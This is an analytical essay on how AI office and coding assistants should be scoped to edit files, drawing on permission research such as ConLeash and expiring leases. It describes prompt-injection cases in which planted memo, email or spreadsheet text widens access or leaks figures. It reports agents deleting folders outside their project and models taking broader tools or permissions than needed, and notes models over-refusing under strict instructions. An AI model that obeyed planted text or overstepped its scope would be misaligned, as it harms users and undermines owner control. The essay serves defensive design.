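Automatic review also hides the decision from the user. With a prompt for each file, an attentive analyst might have noticed last year's budget and refused, which would also have helped the assistant understand what "everywhere" meant. In auto mode, the analyst may first learn of the edit from the finished file, if they open it. Claude Code keeps a separate list of the actions its reviewer blocked, but the analyst would need a list of the edits it allowed, because those would include any overreach the reviewer missed.

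## Fitting permissions to each task

If the analyst chose the files for a task in advance, the file service could block edits to all others, and no automatic reviewer would have to interpret "everywhere". But a request like "update the forecast" doesn't specify a file, and a task may require another file halfway through.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two usual ways of granting permissions on phones do not suit an agent, because asking at installation would involve guesswork and asking at each use would interrupt the user constantly.

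A follow-up request, such as the analyst asking for a summary of the memo, may need different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the software could clear the assistant's context and work out new permissions, which is secure but discards what the assistant has learned. If the software keeps the context, it has to set the new permissions while text from untrusted files is still there.

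### Fixed, inferred and growing scopes

Software can infer the scope each task needs from the request before work starts, rather than applying a fixed scope, such as the open file or the whole account, to every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this with 600 written requests from an invented company. Each request was labeled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. A small language model trained on 500 of the requests predicted the permissions for the other 100. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, limits based on the employee's department reduced exposure, a measure that gives more weight to riskier permissions, by 27.9%. Adding the model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

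The 84.4% includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. It withheld a necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples and no special training, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The researcher had set a limit in advance for real use, which was to withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met it at any setting. The permissions also covered kinds of tools, not particular files. Predicting that a task involves editing slides is much easier than predicting which of three board decks it involves.

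Withholding a permission by mistake does less damage if the assistant can ask for it later. In the design that Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, an agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can acquire more within an outer limit set by its owner. Each added permission is a lease that expires. The software also shows the agent a running penalty for the extra permissions it holds, to encourage it to choose narrow ones and return them early.

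In their worked example, a coding agent has to repair a failed build. It reads the code for six minutes, requests write access, makes the repair and gives up that access after six minutes. If it had requested all its permissions at the start for 20 minutes, it would have held write access more than three times as long. The example is a simulation with invented settings, and nobody has yet tested whether real agents respond to such costs. Similarly, an office assistant would request access to the deck only after calculating the new figures.

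An agent may also pass part of the work to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends passing on only the permissions needed for that part. For instance, an agent that formats the slides does not need to open the memo.

### How ConLeash turns answers into rules

*Options, Not Clicks* (May 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that starts with narrow permissions and widens them based on the user's answers. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Products that use the protocol often offer only "Allow Once" and "Always Allow" for an entire tool, so a user who means to allow searches of one folder may end up allowing searches everywhere.

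ConLeash intercepts each tool call and reduces it to four facts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program. A language model supplies these facts, and fixed logic then makes the decision.

The facts let ConLeash order calls by risk. A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer, and reading is narrower than reading and writing. A call c falls within an approved boundary b if it is no broader in any of the four respects:

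source(c) ⊑ source(b), destination(c) ⊑ destination(b), sensitivity(c) ⊑ sensitivity(b) and effects(c) ⊑ effects(b)

Here ⊑ means "is the same as or narrower than". Some calls can't be compared this way. For example, deleting one file is neither narrower nor broader than reading a folder, so approving one doesn't approve the other.

Suppose the analyst has allowed the assistant to read ordinary files in a folder called "Budget".

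| Next call | What differs from the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another ordinary file in "Budget" | Nothing | Goes ahead |
| Edit that file | Effect | ConLeash asks |
| Read a salary file in "Budget" marked as sensitive | Sensitivity | ConLeash asks |
| Read a file in "Board" | Source | ConLeash asks |
| Email a file from "Budget" to a supplier | Destination and effect | ConLeash asks |

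When several rules cover a call, the most specific one applies, and ConLeash asks the user if the most specific rules conflict. Users can also write absolute prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients, and no later approval overrides them. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data as it moves, so an agent can't remove the "sensitive" mark from the salary file by compressing the file into an archive.

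If a call crosses the boundary, the prompt offers a choice of how much to approve, such as this file, this folder or everything beneath a higher folder. ConLeash saves the answer as a rule and applies it to later calls. If the analyst chooses "this folder", the assistant can edit a second file there without another prompt. That is convenient in a folder of source code, but in a budget folder that also contains last year's final version, it would let the assistant overwrite that version.

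### How well ConLeash works

The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model had generated and they had reviewed. The agent stayed within what the user had approved in 203 of the sequences and crossed a boundary or broke a prohibition in the rest. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped.

The researchers derived the benchmark's correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the results show that the software applies its definition of a boundary consistently, but not that users would draw the boundary in the same place. Small errors also add up over a long task. ConLeash got every decision right in only 82.6% of sequences that used several tool servers, as the budget task might.

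A more persuasive test used 50 sessions of real work from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls in those sessions, 291 crossed a boundary. ConLeash caught 278 of them, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer caught six. The test again used ConLeash's definition of a crossing, and the researchers acknowledge that the reviewer was built to spot actions that are dangerous in themselves. Still, some of the crossings were serious. One agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another, and the reviewer allowed it as an ordinary local file operation.

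ConLeash also takes longer than its headline figure of 8.2 milliseconds per call, which covers only the fixed logic. The language model took another 4.69 seconds per call, which would add almost eight minutes to a 100-call task unless the software could reuse earlier results.

The researchers also had 16 people each complete three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions under ConLeash, where it applied only within a boundary, and in 13.3% under the ordinary prompts, where it covered the whole tool. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos", though many people would phrase a prohibition that way.

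Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of people who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. The sample wasn't random. Participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and more than half used AI agents every day. A researcher moderated each session, which may have made people more polite about the new system. A one-hour session also can't show whether people still choose sensible boundaries after a month, or remember the ones they chose.

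### Predicting what a user would allow

Software could also learn from a user's past choices and answer permission requests on their behalf. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel booking service. They could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once.

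The researchers' model combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people and predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it was limited to high-confidence predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions, so the user would still have to make the rest.

About 69% of the decisions in the test were approvals, so software that approved everything would have been right about that often. With no history of a person's choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time. With history from one to four requests, it was right 77.7% of the time. The test left out every answer that applied only once, and those were probably the harder cases. Even with the full history, the model would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused.

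People were more careful in the five questions, out of 20, where the agent made the mistake of also asking for data it didn't need. In these questions, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% in the other fifteen. Some of this difference may arise because five questions offer fewer chances to choose it. But the proportion who chose "never share" at least once also rose, from 68% to 79%, despite there being fewer questions. The study compares the two kinds of question within one session, so it doesn't show how long people stay cautious after an error.

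Participants still shared a lot of unnecessary data. When they wrongly believed that the agent needed something, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on these answers would learn people's mistakes along with their preferences. It might correctly predict that the analyst would click "Allow" for the wrong department's deck, but that prediction wouldn't justify letting the assistant edit the deck.

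### What agents do when they choose

If neither the user nor the software sets a scope, the agent decides how much access to use. Yang and colleagues found that many models often choose a broader tool than they need. In a typical test scenario, an agent that only has to check a calendar can either read the calendar or open the whole workspace, including emails and files. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used a broader tool in 64.9% of scenarios.

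Instructions helped only a little. The researchers told three small Qwen models to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same level before using a broader one. The models complied less once the narrow tools began to fail, which is when the instruction matters. Training Qwen3-8B on examples and rewarding it for finishing with narrow tools worked better. It then used a broader tool in 27.0% of scenarios, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

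Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem to teach it restraint with tools. One such method cut another Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7, but the model's use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes some sense, since a request to check a calendar isn't harmful.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, each with a defined limit on the authority it required. On new tasks, cases of excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, though these figures come from one selected training run. Tu and Tu recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not in place of them. For an assistant that already works under an enforced scope, the main benefit would be fewer requests to widen that scope.

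Permission dialogs test the same judgment more directly. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested four models on 67 phone tasks in five apps, with four different dialogs per task, for a total of 1,072 trials. Some dialogs asked for a permission the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm. Others asked for one it didn't need, such as microphone access to let the user stop the alarm by voice. The researchers then repeated the trials with a strict instruction to judge whether the permission was necessary and deny it if not.

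| Model | Needed permissions granted | With the strict instruction | Needless permissions granted | With the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 27.9% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 0.0% |

The strict instruction nearly eliminated needless grants, but mostly because the models began refusing everything. An assistant this cautious would often fail to update the deck when the analyst wanted it to. A gentler instruction, to ask whether the current task required the permission, worked better for two of the models. Gemini still granted 94.0% of the needed permissions and 22.7% of the needless ones.

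The models were also inconsistent. The researchers showed them an odd dialog in which a calendar app requested the user's contacts to share playlists. The models granted the request in 6 of 41 trials during music tasks, but in 43 of 56 during calendar tasks. They seem to have paid more attention to whether the app belonged to the task than to the reason given for the request. The dialogs were artificial, and newer models have since replaced at least some of those tested.

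### A written grant for the budget task

Permissions granted for a single task could combine these ideas. When the analyst types "update the forecast", the software drafts a short list of the files the task will probably involve. Suppose the list would let the assistant edit the workbook, the board deck and last year's budget, and read the shared memo. The analyst removes last year's budget from the list and approves the rest.

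| Item | Permission |
|---|---|
| Budget workbook | Read and edit |
| Finance department's board deck | Read and edit |
| Shared memo | Read only |
| Last year's budget | None |
| Sharing or deleting any file | Not allowed |
| Expiry | When the analyst accepts or cancels the work, or after two hours |

The file service would have to enforce this list by file identifier, because several files may have the same name. The analyst could also add a file through a picker, which identifies the exact file. None of the six products described earlier seems to offer a grant like this, although their makers already have most of the parts needed to build one.

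The time limit is necessary because it isn't always clear when a task has ended. The analyst may read the new forecast, go to lunch and never click "Accept". Parkinson and colleagues suggest shorter leases for more powerful permissions, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. If a lease ends before the task does, the assistant has to request it again.

Suppose the memo cites "Sales pipeline Q4", a spreadsheet in the sales department's folder, as the source of the growth assumption. This fifth file isn't in the grant, so the file service blocks the assistant from opening it, even though the analyst's own account could open it. The assistant then asks for permission to read it for the rest of the task.

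Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar case where an agent summarising one software issue finds that it depends on another and decides to cover both. They argue that whether such a change is helpful or a prompt injection depends on where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Here the instruction came from a memo that many colleagues can edit, which is a weak source, but it leads only to reading one relevant spreadsheet, so the analyst could reasonably agree to it. If the memo had told the assistant to email the spreadsheet to a supplier, the grant would already forbid it, and the analyst should want to know who wrote that line.

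Planted text may have influenced the assistant's own explanation, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation in the prompt from facts that the permission system holds. The prompt could name the file, its owner, the original request and the access the assistant wants, and add that the assistant had just read the shared memo.

While it waits, the assistant can work on the slides that don't depend on the growth rate and combine any further requests into one. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, planted text led a coding agent to seek access to dozens of private repositories. The owner saw one request for 22 of them when the agent was supposed to be summarizing public issues, which is far more suspicious than a request for any one repository would have been.

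If the analyst allows access to the fifth file, that permission should expire with the others. Correcting a figure in the file later would require another request, since the analyst agreed only to let the assistant read it.

### Wrong guesses, old permissions and planted text

The software that drafts the grant will sometimes choose the wrong permissions. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it should grant too few permissions rather than too many. At the 21% rate of missing permissions in the test described earlier, an analyst who made ten requests a day would see about two extra prompts, which is tolerable.

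Approving the grants is a larger burden. At ten a day, approval would soon become as routine as for any other prompt, and the analyst might not notice last year's budget on the list. Requests that involve only the open file don't need a written grant, because the analyst has already chosen that file by opening it. For recurring work, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests templates that someone approves in advance. A template for the monthly forecast could name the same workbook and deck each time.

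Asking people to write general rules instead looks less promising. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, people in Yan's experiment with simulated office tasks who wrote their own policies blocked less overreach than either the people who approved each action or the automated review. It may be easier to spot a wrong file on a list than to foresee every kind of mistake.

Permissions also accumulate if nobody removes them. ConLeash saves the user's approvals as rules, and it can't express a limit such as "allow for today". Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can add up to far too much access. Only six of the 21 research proposals surveyed in *How Agents Ask for Permission* clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The survey also found that in May and June 2026, Claude Cowork users had no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions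 started without that access, but reopening an old session restored the old permissions.

Expiry prevents most of this accumulation, but the assistant has to ask again for things the analyst always allows. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the software detect permissions used in most tasks and propose making them permanent. The owner would then decide, because frequent use shows that a permission is useful but not that it is safe to hold all the time.

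Planted text is harder to deal with because it can affect the grant before any work begins. If the analyst pastes in a supplier's email containing the words "and update all previous budgets", the software may add those budgets to the draft grant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes it as circular to let a model write the policy that governs it, since anyone who manipulates the model can then widen its authority. Having a separate model write the policy removes the circularity, but a misleading request can still deceive that model.

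Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose limiting what each source of text can affect. In their system, a language model drafts a temporary grant of permissions, called a lease, from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool's description and the state of the computer. Each source can fill in only its own parts of the lease, and a program with fixed rules checks the lease before the agent changes anything. The lease can narrow the user's authority but never widen it.

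That last guarantee gives less protection in an office than it seems to, because the analyst's account can already edit the old budgets. If the supplier's email caused the software to wrongly add the old budgets to the draft, and the analyst approved the draft without reading it, a deny rule for that folder would still protect the budgets.

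## Arguments for and against editing beyond the open file

None of the six office assistants seems to offer a grant like the analyst's, so their makers still have to choose a default. The argument for making it the open file has four premises:

1. An assistant should hold only the access its present task needs.
2. A user who invokes the assistant in a file designates that file for the task, and no other.
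3. Edits to other files add harm that the user is less likely to see.
4. Approval prompts don't reliably catch those edits.

If all four are true, the assistant should by default be able to edit only the open file. The user could still let it edit other files, and this default does not limit which files it can read.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines a premise about access from Saltzer and Schroeder with one about approval from the research on prompts. None of the vendors, security bodies or researchers discussed so far makes the whole argument. Objections and replies without a named source are also analysis, not anyone's published position.

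### Does the task need only one file?

Anthropic said when promoting its Office add-ins that "most work doesn't live in one application". If updating the forecast means changing both the workbook and the board deck, the assistant needs access to both, and the principle of least privilege is not a reason to restrict it to the workbook.

Miller and colleagues argue that treating security as a separate concern fails because what counts as least authority becomes clear only when somebody makes a request. This is a problem for the open-file limit, which is set before the user asks for anything and allows edits to only one file even when the request is to reconcile five workbooks.

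Even Microsoft, whose Word assistant has the narrowest editing rights of the six products, advises security teams to build an agent's permissions around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket. This counts against limiting edits to the open file, because permissions based on tasks don't depend on which file is open.

The remaining argument is about which permissions to start with when the software can't tell what the task needs. H-BRS's *Explicit authority* (2016), an entry in a repository of design principles, gives a reason to start with few. If a system grants authority implicitly, the user has to find and disable a potentially unlimited set of permissions before the system is safe to use. The analyst would have to think of every file the assistant shouldn't edit, rather than just adding the deck to a short list of files it can.

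Limiting an assistant to the open file by default takes users some extra time. If 30 of every 100 requests need a second file and adding one takes ten seconds, an analyst spends five minutes per hundred requests adding files. Giving the assistant wider access by default would save those five minutes, but repairing one unwanted edit to a shared memo could easily take longer. Someone who updates the same eight files every Monday would lose more time and would want to save the list of files.

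Users are also slow to notice a missing permission unless the assistant reports it. If the assistant updates the workbook and says only that the forecast is done, the analyst may first learn from a board member that the deck still has the old figures. An assistant limited to the open file should therefore list the places where it found old figures but couldn't change them.

### What the user has pointed at

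Yee's *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004) gives the best support for the premise about designation. It contrasts two strategies. In "security by designation", the idea behind the powerbox and Google's Picker, a single act can both choose a file and permit its use. In "security by admonition", a program already has more authority than it needs, and the system warns the user or asks for confirmation before the program uses that authority.

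Yee recommends designation wherever it is feasible. A user who starts the exchange knows why the program needs the authority, but when the program starts it, the user may not have the context to decide whether to grant it.

Typing "put the new figures in the board deck" appears to designate the deck, just as invoking an assistant inside the budget workbook appears to designate the workbook. The premise that the user designates only the open file is therefore false for any request that names another file. An assistant that refused such a request would discard information the user had just supplied, which Yee identifies as one source of tedious security features.

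Adding "until the user names or picks another" would repair the premise. This small concession makes the open-file limit a default that the user can change.

Opening a file may also be too weak a signal to justify letting the assistant edit it. Yee describes how double-clicking could either open a document or launch a program, so people who only wanted to read an email attachment sometimes ran a worm. Opening a contract in Word is similarly ambiguous, because the user may want to change it or only read it. For example, one of Anthropic's sample prompts for Word, "What's the liability cap and is it mutual?", can be answered without editing rights.

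Under least privilege, the right scope for an edit can be smaller or larger than the open file. For a request to reword one clause, it would be that clause. Claude for Word comes close to this when the user selects a passage and asks for a change, because it edits only the selection.

Supporters of wide access can cite an exception that Yee allows. Search tools and disk utilities need access to the whole disk, and users cannot reasonably select every file on it. Yee suggests that users grant this access by installing such programs in a special folder. Choosing Copilot Cowork over the Copilot pane in Word might be a similar way to grant wide access.

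The comparison holds for reading, since a search tool doesn't change the files. For editing, whether it holds depends on whether users know what they are choosing. By Yee's standard, a program should never have abilities that the user is unaware of. Someone who opens Cowork to shorten one report probably doesn't realize it could also rewrite last year's budget.

### Which edits do the most harm?

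An edit to a closed file is harder to notice, but it may also matter less. Suppose the analyst has open a live contract that another firm can see, and a private draft of the same contract is closed. The other firm could see a wrong clause in the live contract within seconds, but nobody else would see one in the draft. In this case, the open-file limit allows the assistant to edit only the riskier file.

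Some rules already restrict actions based on what they affect. Anthropic's connector directory policy bars connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance from enabling irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation. The rule applies whether or not a file is open.

In the contract example, an error's visibility is separate from its cost. Suppose a mistake in the live contract would cost $10,000 if the analyst missed it, and the analyst would miss one in five. A missed mistake in the draft would cost $500, and the analyst would miss nine in ten. The expected loss from a mistake is then $2,000 in the contract and $450 in the draft, even though the analyst is much more likely to miss a mistake in the draft.

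This justifies restricting edits to the live contract, but it is a poor reason to let the assistant edit closed files in general, since the analyst can close the contract and open the draft. Still, defenders of the limit can't assume that users are watching all of an open file. The screen shows only a page or two of a sixty-page contract at a time, and a workbook may have a dozen sheets.

### Safeguards other than prompts

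Someone could accept all the research on the poor record of approval prompts and still favour letting assistants edit beyond the open file, because other safeguards may catch bad edits. Anthropic's marketplace listing, *Claude for Microsoft 365*, advertises that Claude marks up contracts in Word with tracked changes and tracks every cell it changes in Excel. Developers can also use previews, automatic reviewers, deny rules and staged copies.

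However, most of these safeguards are weaker for closed files. Nobody sees tracked changes in the memo until someone opens it, and that person may be a colleague who assumes the new wording is settled. Automatic reviewers have no published error rates for document edits.

Staged copies are the most serious alternative to a strict limit. If Microsoft and Google built staging into their services, it would be much harder to argue that edits to closed files go unseen. The case for a strict limit depends partly on what office software can't yet do, so it could weaken within a few releases.

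Yee gives a reason to keep the scope small even when the safeguards are good. A system can't determine exactly what a user considers acceptable, so it will sometimes warn unnecessarily and sometimes fail to warn when it should. This trade-off gets worse the more a program can attempt beyond what the user would accept. An assistant's prompts and reviewer have fewer chances to fail if it can edit three files than if it can edit three thousand.

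Given the objections, the rule should be more modest than the original conclusion. The assistant should start with access to no more than the open file, and the user should be able to add other files by specifying them.

### Do narrow limits push people towards broader tools?

Restricting an assistant to the open file might make users less safe. According to the substitution argument, people whose assistant can't finish a job will switch to one that can, and that tool will have broader access and fewer safeguards. They may then keep using it for work the restricted assistant could have done.

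Tools with broader access are already available. ChatGPT Work can act across a user's connected applications, files, web tools and desktop, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (2026). An analyst whose assistant in Word can't edit the board deck could try ChatGPT Work within minutes.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to blocked access by granting too much. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns of organisations that widen an agent's permissions whenever it gets an access-denied error, without asking whether it should have the access. Microsoft describes teams that grant an agent an Owner or Admin role to get a pilot going and never narrow it afterwards. However, both examples involve technical staff widening one agent's rights. An office worker who switches products has a similar motive, but it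 is unclear how often this happens.

The more error-prone the broader tool is, the less often analysts have to switch to it before the added errors outweigh the benefits of a strict limit. Suppose there are 100 tasks that each need two files. Two go wrong if the analyst can add the second file to the narrow assistant, one if the analyst makes the second edit by hand, and eight if the analyst uses the broad tool. A strict limit leaves only the last two options, so it leads to more errors than allowing a second file if the analyst uses the broad tool for more than about one task in seven. If the broad tool got only three tasks wrong, the analyst would have to use it for more than half of them.

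These numbers are invented, and real numbers could support either side. A tool with broader access doesn't always have weaker safeguards, as Copilot Cowork's approval prompts show.

The substitution argument is convincing against a limit that users can't lift, but it does little to support wide access by default. If the analyst can add the deck with one click, they have little reason to look for another assistant. If workarounds were reason enough for wide access, they would count against every restriction, including the one that keeps the assistant out of the payroll file.

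Employers can reduce switching to other tools by blocking those tools on company accounts. It is harder to stop an employee from uploading the deck to a personal account, where the employer controls no settings.

### What coding shows

Both sides can cite coding assistants. Developers get a lot of work done by letting these assistants edit whole folders, so wide editing can work for some jobs. But developers have protections that most offices lack.

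The findings about people probably apply best to office assistants, since accountants are likely to become habituated too. The error rates of automatic reviewers apply less well because those reviewers mostly judged commands. Developers' experience of undoing mistakes is the least useful guide to undoing them in a shared memo.

Experience with coding assistants therefore gives designers of office software good reasons to distrust long series of permission prompts, but it doesn't show that it's safe to grant an assistant permission for a whole folder of documents at once.

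### Whose consent counts?

The user's employer also has a claim to decide, because it usually owns the files and can choose which software may change them. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can turn Claude's work across Office files on or off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Work across M365 apps*. They can also decide whether members may let Claude send Gmail messages without asking each time, as TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reports. OpenAI similarly promises that its workspace agents, which a team builds once and shares, operate within the permissions and controls that the organisation sets.

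An administrator gives this consent before anyone has a task. Whoever turned on work across files at the analyst's company didn't know that last year's budget would be open during the analyst's task. The employer's decision is therefore best treated as a limit within which the user still has to choose the files. A user's approval also can't replace permission the employer has withheld.

The memo's co-authors are in a weaker position because they chose neither the assistant nor the task. One could argue that they don't need to, since they knew the analyst had editing rights, and people don't usually ask co-authors for permission before running a spelling checker.

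That seems right when the analyst has read the edits. It is less convincing when the analyst hasn't, because colleagues who share a document rely on one another's judgement, and nobody has judged an unread edit. The speed of the changes also matters, because a colleague can follow three changed sentences but may give up on a memo that an assistant has quickly reworded throughout.

Designation doesn't solve this problem. Yee assumes that the people a system serves agree on what behaviour is acceptable, and treats disputes about policy as a separate matter. If the analyst welcomes automatic edits and a co-author objects to them, a dialog shown only to the analyst won't settle their disagreement.

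Microsoft requires a preview before Copilot adds organisational data to a shared document, which gives collaborators some protection. But the person who made the request also confirms the changes, so collaborators depend on that person to check them carefully.

It would be fairer to limit assistants in shared files to suggestions that a co-author could reject, or to let a file's owner exclude assistants entirely. The open-file limit does neither, and it protects the memo's co-authors only when the analyst is working in another file.

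Co-authors may object to an assistant reading their work as well as editing it. Anthropic says its Office add-ins send the company whatever Claude reads from open workbooks, documents, presentations, email and calendars, and that it deletes this material from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. If an analyst asks Claude a question about a shared memo, a colleague's unfinished paragraph could therefore leave their company even if Claude edits nothing.

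### Who answers for an edit?

The companies' terms place most of the responsibility on the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that users decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agentic features and are responsible for what these features do on their behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits and review what the agent does.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make individual subscribers responsible for all actions Claude takes for them. By using the service, subscribers also promise that they have every permission those actions require. The terms warn that actions may not "operate as you intended". Microsoft (2025) tells users of its consumer Copilot that they are "solely responsible" for the actions they request and the consequences.

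These terms don't cover every office assistant. Microsoft's consumer terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot apps unless otherwise stated for a particular app, and Anthropic has separate commercial terms. Microsoft's August 2026 business terms make customers responsible for any AI agents they create, a category that arguably excludes an assistant built into Word. Microsoft clarified parts of its responsible-use terms on 15 November (*Summary of Changes*, 2026), so organisations should check the current wording.

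Such terms bind only the maker and its customer, and only as far as the law allows. They don't determine whether an employer may discipline the analyst for an edit nobody requested, or what another firm could claim after a bad change to a contract.

The user can still bear most of the loss. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months. A subscriber who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, while the wrong growth rate in the earlier example added $120,000 to the pay budget.

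Users' responsibility for an assistant's edits is a strong argument for narrow defaults. An analyst who has to answer for every edit should decide which files the assistant can change. Users should also be required to set limits only if the product offers suitable ones. Copilot Cowork hardly does, because it has no setting that confines it to certain folders.

A maker could reply that only the user knows what a file is for. The analyst knows that "Budget final v2" is the version the auditors signed, but the software can't tell. This reply is fair when the analyst specified which file to edit, but much weaker when the assistant chose the file under a default that the maker set.

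Users also need records to show what they authorised. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool an agent called but not who authorised the action or under what role. AWS warns that if an agent simply assumes the user's role, nobody can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's in the audit trail.

Claude's Office add-ins keep the chat history in the user's browser, and Anthropic reports that some Windows users are missing theirs after Microsoft's September and October 2026 updates. An analyst whose boss asks why the deck changed might therefore have no copy of the original request, although an employer with an Enterprise plan and the Compliance API could still retrieve the session.

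### Four policies compared

Four policies cover most of the positions in this dispute. The assistant may edit only the open file, all open files once the user has opted in, a set of files the user has chosen, or any file the user can edit, provided a person or another model reviews the edits. The table gives the likely result of each policy in four cases, based on analysis because nobody seems to have tested the policies against one another.

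| Case | Open file only | All open files, by opt-in | A chosen set of files | Everything the user can edit, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures repeated across files | One file is right and the others are out of date | Works if the right files are open and the wrong ones closed | Works if the user remembers every copy | Can update forgotten copies, but also old records |
| A linked workbook | Can break the link but not repair it | Can repair it if both workbooks are open | Can repair it if the user chose both | Can repair it |
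| A contract shared with another firm | Can change the live contract | Can also change other open files | Can edit a private draft and leave the contract alone | Depends on the reviewer knowing who is affected |
| A spreadsheet from an unknown sender | Can damage little besides that spreadsheet | Planted text can reach other open files | Safe if the user chooses no other file | Planted text can reach anything the reviewer lets through |

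Letting the user choose which files the assistant can edit works well in all four cases, but only if the user chooses carefully. Having to choose would also be a nuisance for the many requests that involve a single file. If the open file is selected by default, the user has to do something extra only when the task needs another file.

For repeated figures, the main advantage of the widest policy is that the assistant can find copies the analyst has forgotten, but this requires only permission to read. An assistant limited to editing files the analyst has chosen could still search more widely, report that the old revenue figure also appears in a sales presentation, and let the analyst decide whether to add that file. This would provide most of the benefit without the risk of the assistant changing last year's budget, though wide read access carries its own risk of leaks.

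Linked workbooks are the hardest case for the open-file limit. Suppose the staffing model takes its revenue figure from cell B12 of the budget, and the assistant inserts a row in the budget that moves the figure to B13. Excel normally adjusts the staffing model's formula if both workbooks are open. If the staffing model is closed, its formula may still point to B12, which now holds something else. The assistant would then have damaged a file it didn't edit, and under the strictest policy it couldn't repair the damage. An assistant limited to the open file should therefore warn the user before changing a workbook's layout if it can tell that other workbooks depend on it.

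With the shared contract, the first step is to keep the assistant's changes out of the live version, which the analyst could do by letting it edit a private draft and only read the contract. Opting in to all open files adds a risk if an internal memo with the company's highest acceptable price is open, because the assistant might copy the price into the contract. Limiting edits to the open contract wouldn't prevent this if the assistant could still read the memo.

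Automatic review alone is also unsuitable in this case because the other firm's interests are at stake. For AI services under its general services agreement, Microsoft requires appropriate human oversight of actions that may have a consequential impact on anyone's legal or financial position. Many contract edits would qualify. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes an Anthropic clause advising users to check their authority and confidentiality obligations before Claude acts on another company's service. The analyst may be allowed to edit the contract but not to share it with an AI company.

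For the spreadsheet from an unknown sender, the narrowest policy works well if the assistant can't read other files either. If it can, text planted in the spreadsheet might lead it to copy confidential figures into a hidden sheet, which the analyst might then send back to the sender. A chosen set has the same weakness if the analyst adds the budget workbook to import the sender's figures. The safest approach is to split the work into two tasks. In the first, the assistant extracts the figures with access only to the sender's file. The analyst then checks them and pastes only the numbers into the budget. The assistant starts the second task without access to the sender's file or the earlier conversation.
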